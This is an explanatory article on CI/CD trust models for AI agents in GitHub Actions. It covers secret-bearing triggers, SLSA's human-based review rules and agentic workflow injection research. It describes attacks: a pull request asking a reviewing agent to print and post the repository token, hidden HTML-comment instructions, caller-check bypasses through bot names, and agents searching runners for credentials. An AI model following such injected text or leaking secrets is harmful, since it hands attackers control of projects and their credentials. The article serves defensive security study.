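# CI/CD trust models when AI agents can write to repositories and use cloud credentials

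## How does a CI/CD pipeline work, and where do agents enter it?

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of automatically building, testing and releasing software each time its source code changes. The automated jobs that do this work make up a CI/CD pipeline. They need credentials, such as permission to write to the code repository, a key to a cloud account, or a token for publishing packages under the project's name. A pipeline's trust model is the set of rules that determine who can start a job, whose code the job runs and which credentials it holds. Platform developers wrote those rules for people, whom a project can admit, question and expel, and for scripts, which follow the steps their authors wrote. Since about 2025, software teams have been adding AI agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own steps to complete a task.

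Much of the published research on agents in pipelines concerns GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. Following one change through it shows where the credentials are.

### One change, from proposal to release

Suppose a company publishes an open-source library and also runs it as a web service. A stranger finds a bug in the library but doesn't have permission to write to its repository, so she fixes the bug in a fork, which is her own copy of the repository. She then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the maintainers can review before they merge it.

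Opening the pull request is an event, and GitHub responds by looking in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory for workflow files that name this event. A workflow file specifies which jobs run, on which event and with which permissions. GitHub defines a job as a set of steps that run on the same machine, called the runner. The steps run in order unless the author arranges otherwise. Each step either runs a script or calls an action, a reusable piece of code that often comes from someone else's repository. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine as the runner, though an organisation can also provide its own machines. Because the steps of a job share a runner, a test step can use the program that a build step compiled, but it can also read a credential that an earlier step left on the disk.

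Before each job begins, GitHub creates a token for it called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The job can use this token to read the repository's code and, where the permissions allow, push commits, post comments or publish a release. The token works only on the workflow's repository. It expires when the job ends, and on GitHub's own runners it lasts at most six hours. To prevent loops, most events that a job causes with this token don't start new workflows. A pull request that a job opens or updates with the token does create new runs, but according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, these wait until a user with write access approves them.

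A job may need credentials other than the repository token, such as a cloud key or a publishing token. Maintainers store these as secrets, and GitHub passes a secret to a job whose workflow file refers to it.

After the tests pass, a maintainer reviews the change. If the project requires two-party review, a second trusted person must also approve it. Busy projects then put the change in a merge queue, where another event triggers the required tests again on the code as it will be after merging. Merging updates the main branch, which GitHub treats as a push. Workflows triggered by a push can use the repository's secrets, on the reasoning that only collaborators can push.

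Next, when a maintainer publishes a new version, a release event can start a job that uploads the package to a public registry. Another job deploys the web service. It logs in to the company's cloud account, either with a stored key or through identity federation (which exchanges a signed statement about the running job for a temporary cloud credential), and replaces the old version with the new one. The stranger's code now runs in production, though she never held a credential herself. Her code gained its authority when it was merged, and the rules that apply before the merge exist to stop it from gaining any sooner.

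GitLab, a rival code host, has much the same parts, mostly under other names. A pull request is called a merge request, a workflow run is a pipeline, and the repository token is the `CI_JOB_TOKEN`. Runners have the same name on both. The workflow files correspond to a file called `.gitlab-ci.yml`. Secrets are usually stored as CI/CD variables, which maintainers can restrict to jobs on protected branches. When a merge request comes from a fork, GitLab by default runs its pipeline in the fork's project, with the fork's credentials.

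### Two triggers for a stranger's pull request

Before the merge, the pipeline has to test code from someone the project has no reason to trust. On GitHub, the same pull request activity can trigger a job through either of two events, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. When the change comes from a fork, `pull_request` gives the job no secrets apart from a read-only repository token, while `pull_request_target` gives it access to the project's secrets and a token that can write to the repository.

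Under `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the merge commit, which is the repository as it would look with the change applied. An outside contributor can therefore edit the workflow file and control what the job does. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, this is why the platform makes the job's token read-only and withholds other secrets. Hostile code can still run in the job, but there is little there for it to steal. If the contributor is a first-time one, a maintainer may also have to approve the run.

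These limits apply to forks, not to every use of `pull_request`. RunsOn, a vendor of runners, points out that a pull request from a branch in the same repository gets the usual token and secrets because its author already has write access. Pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, are an exception and get a read-only token. In private repositories, an administrator can also send write tokens and secrets to workflows from forks.

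Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch of the project's own repository. The standard checkout step, which copies the code onto the runner, also uses that branch. Because the runner executes none of the outsider's code, GitHub considers it safe to provide the secrets. The event suits tasks like labelling an outsider's pull request or commenting on it.

The risk arises when the same job runs an outsider's code and uses a secret. For example, the tests may need a package from a private registry, so the maintainers choose `pull_request_target` to get the secret, then set the checkout step to fetch the outsider's version of the code. Copying the files is harmless by itself, but the next step runs `make test`, which executes the outsider's Makefile with access to the project's credentials. GitHub calls this pattern a "pwn request" and considers it the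 root cause of multiple supply-chain compromises. The same mistake can happen with other events that carry secrets, including the one triggered by a comment on an issue.

In June 2026, GitHub released a version of the checkout step that refuses the common forms of the pattern, and announced that the older supported versions would follow in July (GitHub, 2026). This does not stop a workflow that fetches the fork's code with another command. GitHub then scheduled a broader change for 2 December, a month later than first planned. It would block the `pull_request_target` event by default in all public repositories unless a maintainer's policy explicitly allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private and internal repositories would keep the old behaviour.

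### What an agent adds

The safety of `pull_request_target` depends on what the job executes. GitHub tells maintainers to ensure that a fork's code is "only ever inspected as data and never executed". This rule is workable for scripts. For example, a labelling script that searches a pull request's title for "docs" will either add the label or leave it off, whatever else the title contains.

If the maintainers add a step that asks the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's packaged agent for GitHub workflows, to review every pull request, the agent reads each request's title, description and changed files, including ordinary English as well as code. It decides at run time which file to open next, which command to run and what to write in its comment, and the workflow file need not list those choices in advance. The agent acts with the job's authority. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying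 and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that it may inherit access to the files on the runner, the token's permissions and external credentials. A stranger's text can therefore change what the job does even when the agent is only inspecting that text as data.

Prompt injection exploits this fact. An attacker places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The model receives the maintainers' instructions and the attacker's text together and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running such attacks against live GitHub workflows, gives the example of a pull request whose description asks the reviewing agent to first run a command that prints the stored repository token, then paste the output into its reply. The attack works without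 running any code from the pull request, and a plausible English sentence may be enough to take control of the agent's behaviour.

Agents end up in jobs with secrets because they usually need credentials for the company that serves their model, and maintainers normally store these as a secret. Under `pull_request`, a job triggered by a change from a fork does not get that secret, so the agent cannot start. In their experiments, Isbarov and colleagues had to switch the workflow for Google's Gemini agent from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` before it could review pull requests from forks. Maintainers who want an agent to read outsiders' contributions without a human in between face the same problem. Some will use issue or comment events instead. Strangers can also trigger these events, and the resulting jobs also have access to secrets, but GitHub's new default block does not cover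 these events.

### Three routes to write access

An agent can get write access as a step in a workflow, as a hosted coding agent with its own account, or as a program on a developer's machine. The credentials it can access differ considerably between these routes.

**A step inside a workflow.** The agent works on the runner with the repository token and any secrets the job exposes to it. It may also be able to read what earlier steps left behind. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested, the standard checkout step had written the repository token to a configuration file beside the code, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a study by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that Google's login step saves service-account credentials in the job's working directory, Azure's saves its credentials in a hidden directory,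 and Docker's stores the password to an image registry. A workflow author who passes the agent no cloud key may still have put one on the same disk.

What an agent can do with these credentials depends on which tools its vendor enables. Wiz found that, by default, the Claude Code Action can edit files and push commits, but its shell can run only Git commands. OpenAI's Codex Action runs its shell in a sandbox and can write only inside the workspace. The Gemini action can write files, push commits, open pull requests and fork repositories, and it has a limited shell. GitHub's `ai-inference` action has no shell and cannot write files.

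Vendors also differ on who can trigger the agent. By default, the Claude and Codex actions respond only to users and apps with write access, while the Gemini action leaves that check to the workflow's author. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions that their makers or a keyword search had identified as AI-assisted, and found explicit control over the caller's identity in only 21.

Use of this route is easy to observe because workflow files in public repositories are searchable. Isbarov and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, GitHub's code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that reference the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that reference the Codex Action and 1,600 that reference the Gemini one. Wiz had earlier put the Claude figure at over 12,000 public workflows, but it does not describe its method, so the gap is only a rough sign of growth. These counts may also include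 files that belong to abandoned projects or give their agents no permission to write.

Wang and colleagues collected a broader sample of 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories by searching for any of the AI-assisted actions on their list. Only 160 of those actions call an agent that can act. Another 572 use a language model in a more limited way, typically to return text, and 301 contain no language model. The label "AI-assisted" on a marketplace listing is therefore poor evidence that an agent has write access.

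**A hosted coding agent with its own account**, such as GitHub's Copilot coding agent, takes a task from a developer, works on machines that the host controls, and submits the result as a pull request. It can use the credentials that the host issues for the session and any secrets that administrators expose to it. It has no access to files on the developer's laptop, and no cloud login unless somebody supplies one.

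The agent's indirect reach is harder to limit, because a change it pushes may start workflows that hold their own credentials. By default, every user with write access to a repository can trigger its workflows. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let an administrator allow a contributor to write code but not run the pipeline. The rules list Copilot as a separate kind of actor from human users and from GitHub Apps, the accounts that third-party integrations use. Copilot's other safeguards concern the code it produces. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026), since October 2025 the agent has scanned its own changes for vulnerabilities, risky dependencies and exposed secrets, and reported what it did in the pull request's summary. These scans can catch a password in the code, but they don't limit what the agent's token can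 do.

An agent can run as **a program on a developer's machine**, in a terminal or an editor, under the developer's own user account. Unless a sandbox confines it, it can read whatever the developer can read. On a typical machine, this might include the keys for pushing code, the saved login of GitHub's command-line tool, cloud profiles and tokens for package registries. These saved credentials may cover every repository the developer works on and can last for months, whereas a workflow's repository token covers one repository and expires within hours.

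The platform also has little information to show that an agent was involved, since it attributes a push made with the developer's credentials to the developer. If the agent opens a pull request from a branch in the same repository, jobs triggered by `pull_request` get the usual secrets because GitHub treats the author as a person with write access. The developer is present for much of this and can refuse a command before it runs, but how much protection that gives depends on whether they read the commands they approve.

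## Which CI/CD security rules assume a human actor?

Security rules reflect the attackers they were written to stop. Three widely used models describe those attackers for CI/CD. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well a project protects its software against tampering. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) released a list of the top ten CI/CD security risks in 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers similar topics in *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024).

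### The attackers in the established models

Chandramouli and colleagues divide malicious actors into outsiders who seek privileged access and disgruntled employees or contractors who may already have it. They also cover engineers who mean no harm but handle secrets carelessly. The SLSA and OWASP lists are organized by attack rather than by type of attacker, but many of their cases involve an outsider submitting code, someone using a stolen account, a malicious insider or a compromised dependency.

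The outsider tries to get the pipeline to run hostile code before anyone has accepted it. OWASP calls this poisoned pipeline execution. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker edits the pipeline's configuration file, from an indirect form, in which the attacker edits a file it refers to, such as a makefile or a unit test. The paper also has a category for attackers with no direct access to the repository.

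The platform treats every push from an account as the owner's, so someone who steals the account can push changes without exploiting a flaw in the pipeline. *Threats and mitigations*, from an early version of the SLSA specification, gives the example of an attacker who guesses a maintainer's weak password, logs in and pushes changes. An insider can use their own access. At the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. According to SLSA, two-person review could have caught it.

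A compromised dependency brings hostile code into a project through something it already uses. In March 2025, an attack aimed at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase expanded into a widespread compromise involving `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that other projects call from their workflows. *Poisoned Pipeline Execution*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, cites an investigation of the incident. A job runs the actions it calls with the job's own access, so a team can review every line of its own code and still run an attacker's. DZone, a site for developers, points out that a pipeline will also keep trusting an action's tag after someone has moved it to different code.

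In each of these cases, a hostile person either acts directly or supplies hostile code. The defences check who the person is, whether the project trusts them, whether a colleague approves the change and whether anyone has altered the code. An agent under prompt injection can pass all of these checks. Nobody has taken over its account or altered its code, but it is following an attacker's instructions.

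### Three human roles and one robot

SLSA's definitions show how much the rules depend on people. The source track in SLSA version 1.2 sets requirements for how changes enter a repository. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a preserved history with tamper-resistant evidence of who changed what. At Level 3, the platform must enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches, and at Level 4 it must also enforce two-party review.

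SLSA's *Source* page defines four roles, three of which it describes as "a human". An administrator can perform privileged operations, such as modifying the change history or a security policy. A trusted person has the organisation's authorisation to propose and approve changes. An untrusted person has limited access and may propose or review changes but not approve them. The fourth role, the trusted robot, is the only one for automation. The organisation has authorised it to act in "explicitly defined contexts", and its "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced".

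SLSA has no role for an agent that fails its definition of a trusted robot, even if the agent opens pull requests every day. An earlier draft defined a trusted robot more broadly, as automation with an authentic identity that the organisation had authorised to "propose and/or approve changes". Version 1.2 removed the reference to approval and added the condition about influence.

Under the two-party rule, at least two trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA accepts two combinations:

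- A trusted person uploads the change and a different trusted person reviews it.
- Two different trusted persons review the change, whoever uploaded it.

Because the rule defines a trusted person as a human, an agent cannot be either of the two trusted people it requires. If an agent uploads a change from its own account, two people must review it. But if a developer runs the same agent on her laptop and uploads the change as her own, only one other person must review it, because her upload counts as agreement. That presumption is fair when she wrote the change herself, but weaker when the agent wrote it and she may have only skimmed it.

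SLSA originally explained the rule as an approximation. A project wants to guarantee that each change reflects the producer's intent, but an organisation's intent is hard to define, so approval by two authorised representatives stands in for it. According to SLSA (2025), contributors had deferred the rule because they could not agree on whether to include it. They returned to it because it was the strongest control against many of the listed ways to get a bad change into the source. They placed it at the highest level because it is hard for small projects to adopt, especially those with a single maintainer.

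Even among people, the approximation has gaps. Version 1.2 of SLSA does not address collusion between two trusted people, or reviewers who are fooled by a disguised flaw or approve without reading. Two-party review works to the extent that the two people judge independently and have something to lose. An organisation can ask them why they approved a change, and it can remove their access. SLSA's build track relies on such consequences explicitly, as Level 2 is meant to deter adversaries "such as employees who face risk of getting fired". That risk does not deter an agent. Its operator may face consequences but may never have seen what the agent did.

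SLSA version 1.2 allows an organisation to grant a trusted robot a "perpetual exception" to a policy, so that a bot can merge a change that two people have not reviewed. Its examples are Dependabot and bots that move code between repositories. Yet the threats section of the same version calls for two people to review all changes, "even changes authored by robots", and recommends removing exceptions in general because attackers look for them. The early SLSA threats page left open whether locked-down robot accounts should have an exception, with an unfinished note that human review of a robot's changes may be impractical. Version 1.2 contains both answers, so a team that lets an agent merge its own changes and an auditor who objects can each cite it.

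Version 0.1 tied its rules even more closely to people. SLSA's *Requirements* page defined strong authentication as authentication that "maps back to a specific person" using a theft-resistant method, such as a hardware security key. Both parties to a review had to authenticate this way. Version 1.2 requires the platform to authenticate actors and document how it identifies them, but does not require anyone to map accounts to legal identities. Its stated reason is that open-source projects often care less about a contributor's legal name than about the history and behaviour of their handle.

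This allows for an agent's account in the change history, but the account's reputation may not mean what a person's would. A person who has sent a hundred good patches has given some evidence of her competence and intentions. An agent with the same record may still follow a hostile instruction in the next issue it reads, even one written by someone with no record.

SLSA defines source as an artifact that was "directly authored or reviewed by persons", and it doesn't trace provenance any further back. When an agent writes the code, some of the most useful evidence comes from before that point. The TODO Group (2026), a network of corporate open-source offices, says existing supply-chain mechanisms may not fully capture facts such as which model or agent took part, which instructions guided it and how much human review the result received.

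### Would an agent count as a trusted robot?

Suppose the maintainers from the earlier example let their reviewing agent push small fixes as well as comment on pull requests. They pin the action's version, choose a specific model and keep the prompt in a file that nobody can edit alone. The workflow file defines the event and repository in which the agent acts. Under a literal reading of SLSA's definition, this agent is a trusted robot because no single person can influence its identity or codebase.

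A stranger then opens a pull request with an instruction in the description, and the agent follows it. The agent's account and code are unchanged, but one untrusted person has decided how it uses its write access. The definition requires a robot's code to be protected because controlling a conventional bot's code largely means controlling its behaviour. An agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads, which the definition does not mention.

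One could read "codebase" more broadly, to cover anything the robot may treat as an instruction. An agent would then fail the test whenever it read text from someone who could steer it, which would rule out most agents that sort public issues or review outside contributions. An agent that runs each night on reviewed files from the main branch might still pass, if it doesn't also browse the web or read bug reports. SLSA does not specify which reading applies. The broader one fits the purpose of two-party review better, because an exception is safe only if no one person can use the robot to get a change merged.

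This test should not be so strict that it excludes every bot. Anyone who publishes a new version of a package can cause Dependabot to propose an update, so outsiders influence Dependabot too. But they can't make it delete a workflow or post a token in a comment. Their influence is narrow but not harmless, because the new version may be malicious, and a project that lets Dependabot merge updates without review accepts that risk. An outsider who influences an agent may be able to choose among all the actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow.

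SLSA's rule against one person controlling several accounts has the same problem. Under this rule, producers should track everyone who has review permission and can independently control a privileged bot, so that no one can propose a change with one account and approve it with another. For a conventional bot, these are the few reviewers who hold its credentials or can change its code. If the bot is an agent that takes instructions from issues, the list could include every reviewer, because every reviewer can write an issue.

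### Deterministic automation and the shared trust domain

Pipelines also assume that scripts do only what they were written to do. *Under the hood*, GitHub's account of the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in Actions, links this assumption to the runner's default setup. Everything in an Actions job runs in one trust domain, so all its processes can reach the same files, credentials and network. GitHub calls this "a feature for deterministic automation" because it gives steps broad access, makes them easy to combine and performs well.

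A job might log in to a cloud account, run some tests and upload the result. The test step could read the credential that the login step leaves on the disk, but a maintainer can open the test script and see that it doesn't. If each step were isolated, the workflow's author would have to pass every file and credential between steps explicitly, to prevent access that the script doesn't attempt.

If an agent replaces the test script and is asked to find out why the tests fail, it may sensibly look through configuration files and environment variables. The maintainer can't tell from the workflow file whether the agent will open the one that holds the credential. Hostile text makes this worse because, according to GitHub, an agent with a shell that has been manipulated by prompt injection can search configuration files, SSH keys, workflow logs and `/proc`, the directory where Linux exposes the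 state of running processes. It can then upload any secrets to the web or encode them in a public comment.

The word "deterministic" can mislead here. Strictly, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Agents usually don't, but making them deterministic would not solve the problem, since a repeatable agent would follow the same malicious instruction every time. Ordinary pipelines aren't strictly deterministic either, because tests fail intermittently and downloads change between runs. The useful property of a script is that its author decides in advance what it can do with each input, and others can check this by reading it.

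In its guiding principles, SLSA similarly advises projects to trust code rather than individuals, because code is "static and analyzable" while people make mistakes, lose their credentials and sometimes act maliciously. An agent fits neither description well. A reviewer can analyse the software that connects the model to its tools, but cannot use that analysis to predict which tool the model will call after reading a particular bug report.

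SLSA version 0.1 required build scripts to be predictable. A script had to define every step of the build. At the highest level, the build also had to be hermetic, meaning that it declared all its inputs in advance and ran without network access. A build that runs an agent can formally meet the scripting requirement because the workflow file contains the command that starts the agent, but the file doesn't contain the commands the agent will choose afterwards. If the agent calls a hosted model during the build, the build cannot be hermetic because it needs network access.

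Those stricter requirements are not in force today. Version 1.2 of SLSA mentions hermetic builds only as a possible part of a future level. The current top build level requires the platform to prevent builds from influencing one another and to keep the key that signs the build's provenance away from the user's steps. This places the boundary around the whole build, so a project could meet the requirements with an agent and a cloud credential on the same runner.

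In the NIST guidance, Chandramouli and colleagues recommend verifying the inputs and outputs of each build step to ensure that the expected component has carried out the correct steps. A team can specify those steps in advance for a compiler, but not for an agent, because the team uses an agent so that the model can choose the steps. With an agent, the team can still verify that the right program ran on the right files.

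The shared trust domain was already a risk before agents, because a compromised action could exploit it. An agent makes it easier to exploit, because the attacker may no longer have to get code into the job or find a script that handles input unsafely. In its design for Agentic Workflows, GitHub therefore assumes that an agent will try to read and write state it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

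### What everyday controls assume

Most developers encounter the trust model through a few platform settings rather than a formal standard, and those settings are based on assumptions of their own.

| Control | What it assumes about the actor | Does it hold for an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | A person can give a second proof of identity that a password thief lacks. | No. An agent usually acts with a token or a session that already exists, so it meets no second check. |
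| Approval for first-time contributors | The danger lies in a newcomer's code, and an accepted change is evidence of good faith. | Weakly. An attack on an agent may be ordinary prose, and the agent's own good record does not protect it from the next piece of text. |
| Required reviewers | Reviewers are people who read the change, judge it independently and answer for their decision. | Yes for changes an agent writes, if only people's approvals count. No if another agent's approval can replace a person's. |
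| Ban on self-approval | Each account represents a separate actor. | Not by itself. A developer can direct an agent that has its own account, then approve the agent's work. |
| Commit signing | The holder of the signing key made the change or stands behind it. | In part. The signature still protects the commit from alteration, but does not reveal who chose its contents. |

Two-factor login is still worthwhile for the people in a project because their accounts remain targets. It protects against account theft, but an attacker can use prompt injection without stealing the agent's account.

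Automation could satisfy a required-reviewer rule before AI agents were common. BoostSecurity, a security company, points out that in organisations dating from before January 2022, GitHub's default settings let a workflow approve pull requests with its repository token. An attacker who could open a pull request from within the project could include a malicious workflow alongside the malicious code, and the workflow would approve the request as soon as it opened. GitHub counted that approval, but it would not count towards two-party review under SLSA's current definition, which requires a human approver. A project that wants the same protection needs to check that its platform's settings also require one.

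Self-approval rules are easier to get around, because a platform can compare accounts but can't tell who made the decision. GitHub's *Actions* announcement on self-reviews introduced an option that stops required reviewers from approving deployments they started themselves, so a different reviewer has to sign off. But if an agent's account starts the deployment at a developer's request, a rule that checks only who triggered the run will accept that developer as the different reviewer, even though the developer also decided to start the deployment.

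Whether a signing rule assumes a human actor depends largely on what a team takes a valid signature to prove. Chandramouli and colleagues treat signature verification as a basis for trusting artifacts and repositories, and a valid signature shows that nobody has altered what the key's holder signed. But according to DZone, it identifies the signer and not how the software was built. An agent on a developer's machine may be able to sign commits with the developer's key. The signature would be valid, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had written the change.

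### The objection that bots were never human

A security engineer might argue that an AI agent is just another non-human account, so existing advice already covers it. Pipelines have always contained bots and service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. The standard advice for them is least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its task requires.

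This objection has considerable support in the established models. A 2023 Intelligent CIO white paper on the top ten risks describes controls that stop any "single entity (human or application)" from pushing code through a pipeline without strict review. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Inadequate Identity and Access Management?* explains that OWASP's identity risk covers both machine and human accounts. Chandramouli and colleagues note that an actor in the supply chain can be non-human, such as a build orchestrator. OWASP also has a 2025 list of risks for non-human identities, which, according to GitGuardian, includes leaked secrets and excessive privileges. GitGuardian says these identities now outnumber humans by 100 to 1, though as a vendor in this market it has an interest in a large number.

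The objection is right that least privilege is valuable, because a limit on permissions works without anyone having to predict what the agent will do. If the only token an agent can reach is read-only, the agent can't use it to push code, even if something it reads persuades it to try. Many dangerous agent setups also involve familiar mistakes, such as a token with needless write access, a cloud key left on the runner's disk, or a trigger that gives secrets to a job handling untrusted input. Teams should fix those mistakes whether or not they use AI.

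Least privilege is much harder to work out for an agent than for a simple script. A labelling script needs to read a title and add a label, and its author can grant exactly those permissions. An agent that fixes bugs might need to run almost anything in the repository. GitHub acknowledges that coding work requires broad access to compilers, interpreters, scripts and repository state, and that there is a trade-off between restricting an agent and keeping it useful. Even the minimum permissions such an agent needs may be enough to cause serious harm.

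Permissions also control which operations an agent may perform, but not on whose behalf it performs them. An agent may need permission to open issues and pull requests, for example. GitHub warns that prompt injection could make such an agent flood a repository with pointless ones or add objectionable links, without using any secret. A program that misuses its authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. The problem long predates language models, and SLSA cites it as one reason access controls are difficult to configure correctly. A conventional confused deputy usually has a particular bug that a developer can fix, such as a script that inserts a pull request's title into a shell command. But an agent has to act on the meaning of the text it reads, so there may be no single faulty line to fix.

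The usual warning signs may also be missing. When an attacker takes over an ordinary service account, defenders can look for a stolen credential or altered code. An agent hijacked by prompt injection may use its own credential, run its approved code and perform only permitted operations. Its logs would look much like those of normal work, so defenders would also need to examine the text that prompted the operations.

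Finally, least privilege adds little to two-party review. An administrator can restrict an agent's approval permission to one repository or one kind of file. But two-party review is meant to provide evidence that the organisation intended the change, and under SLSA, the agreement of two authorised people counts as that evidence. If text written by a stranger can cause the agent to approve a change, that approval is poor evidence of the organisation's intent, however narrow the agent's permission.

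## How can text from a stranger direct an agent inside a pipeline?

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue (a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature) on a public repository. Busy projects receive more issues than their maintainers can comfortably read, so some have a language model sort, label or answer each new one. A stranger who opens an issue can therefore put text into a job that runs with the project's authority.

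Agentic workflow injection, as Wang and colleagues call it, occurs when a workflow puts text that an outsider controls into a model's prompt or something else an agent reads, and that text changes what the agent or the rest of the workflow does. The attacker in their threat model can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments, but can't edit workflow files, push to protected branches or read secrets. The attacker also hasn't broken into GitHub, the runner, the model's provider or a maintainer's account.

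### From an issue to a privileged step

The flaw has two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, the outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent misuses them. In prompt-to-script injection, the text shapes the model's answer, and a later step of the workflow acts on that answer. The second pattern works even if the model can only return text, because an ordinary script carries out the action.

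A workflow from OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent, contained both patterns. It used two jobs to label new issues. The first called the Codex Action with a prompt that combined the issue's title and body with the maintainers' instructions for choosing labels and returning them as a list. The maintainers had set the action's list of permitted users to a wildcard, so anyone's issue could start the action. The second job extracted the labels from the agent's final message and ran a GitHub command to add each one to the issue.

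Suppose a stranger opens an issue that describes a crash and includes a sentence addressed to the model. The model may treat the sentence as part of its task and use whatever tools the first job gives it, which is prompt-to-agent injection. In prompt-to-script injection, the model just returns the labels the stranger wants, and the second job's script applies them as if the project had chosen them.

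A wrong label does little harm, but the same arrangement is riskier when the model's answer controls more than the label. In an example workflow that Google published for its Gemini action, the model returned issue numbers as well as labels. The script that applied the labels checked them, but it didn't check whether the numbers matched the issues the model had been given. Text in one issue could therefore change the labels on another issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after they reported the flaw.

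GitHub's own template for summarising new issues had a worse flaw. It prompted a model for a short summary, then pasted the output into a shell command between single quotation marks. If the output contained a single quotation mark, the shell could treat the text after it as commands. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues flagged still used the old version.

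### Influence over meaning

Workflows were vulnerable to injection before they used language models. In ordinary script injection, a workflow pastes a value such as a pull request's title into a shell command, and an attacker writes a title that closes the quoted string and adds a command. The attacker's text has to fit the syntax of that particular shell and line.

InfoQ (2026), reporting on a campaign of attacks against GitHub workflows, advises maintainers to prevent this problem by putting such values in environment variables instead of pasting them into the script. When the script then refers to the variable in quotation marks, the shell reliably treats its contents as a single piece of text, whatever characters it contains, because shell grammar distinguishes commands from data.

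A prompt has no comparable grammar. The attacker needs only a sentence that the model treats as relevant to its task, and can phrase it in countless ways. The sentence can look like part of an ordinary bug report, so a filter for dangerous characters won't catch it. Many maintainers add a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore injection attempts, but Wang and colleagues do not count this as a safeguard because the model interprets that line together with the hostile text.

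The text can also be invisible to people. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories that use AI-assisted workflows, including one in an HTML comment inside an issue. GitHub doesn't display such comments on the page, but a model that receives the raw text can read them. A maintainer might see nothing wrong with the issue and ask the agent to handle it. In configuration-file injection, the hostile text arrives in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent's software loads as trusted instructions.

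An attacker can also combine prompt injection with script injection. In GitHub's summary template, the attacker's text would prompt the model to write a quotation mark, which would end the quoted string in the script and let whatever follows run as code. A safer script prevents this, but the attacker can still influence what the summary says.

### Following the text through 13,392 workflows

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI to find out how common these paths are. The tool reads workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which marks data an attacker can control and follows it through a program to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation.

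TaintAWI first marks event fields that outsiders can write, such as an issue's title or a comment's body. It then builds a graph of how values move through the workflow, including between jobs. If marked text reaches the prompt of an action that has tools, TaintAWI reports prompt-to-agent injection.

Conventional taint analysis can't track text through a model, because the code doesn't show how the model's output depends on its input. TaintAWI therefore assumes that if any part of the prompt is marked, everything the model returns is marked too. If that output reaches a step that can change the repository or run a command, the tool reports prompt-to-script injection. In the labelling example, it traces the issue's title into the prompt, through the agent's final message and into the command that adds labels.

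The assumption is cautious, since a model may ignore the hostile text. But without it, the tool would have missed every prompt-to-script case. Finally, TaintAWI discards paths that an outsider can't start, such as those in workflows that run the agent only for project members.

The tool also needs labels showing which inputs of each action become prompts and which outputs come from a model. To produce them, Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the 1,033 AI-assisted actions, and checked a random sample of 100 by hand. The model's labels matched their own in 95.9% of the fields compared. They found that 453 actions let a workflow's author supply a prompt and 371 pass a model's output to later steps.

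Only 21 of these actions control who may call them, but that count somewhat exaggerates the problem because many of the others contain no language model and have less need for such a control. The Claude and Codex actions both check who calls them, and they account for 5,704 of the 7,258 workflow references to the ten most widely used actions. Most users of popular agents therefore have a caller check available, though they can switch it off, as OpenAI's maintainers did for the labelling workflow.

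Caller checks have also had flaws. Wiz found that the Claude and Codex actions recognised bots by their names. If a workflow allowed all bots, an attacker could start the agent with a new GitHub App. If it allowed one named bot and nobody had registered that name, the attacker could register it. Wiz also used a comment to make Dependabot act on an outsider's pull request, so the run appeared to come from Dependabot. These bypasses work only where maintainers have relaxed the default settings. In response, OpenAI added a setting for specific bots and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically, and Anthropic clarified its documentation.

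A sound caller check restricts who can start the agent, but the agent may still read text written by a stranger. TaintAWI treats an effective check as closing the path, so its results would generally leave out attacks in which a trusted person starts the agent on a stranger's issue.

### What "confirmed" means

Wang and colleagues ran the tool on all 13,392 workflows in their sample. It found a path from outside text to a prompt or a sensitive step in 881 of them. It classified 362 of these as protected by an effective guard and reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable, or 3.7% of the sample. Other people had already reported 153 of these, but they remained unfixed. The other 343 were previously unknown.

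The paper counts the 496 cases as confirmed because the researchers read the workflows and judged that an attacker in their threat model could exploit them. They did not attack each repository, and they acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is unavailable or the workflow fails when it runs. The 496 cases are best understood as unsafe designs. Isbarov and colleagues tested a separate question, whether a model follows the hostile text, by running attacks on live workflows.

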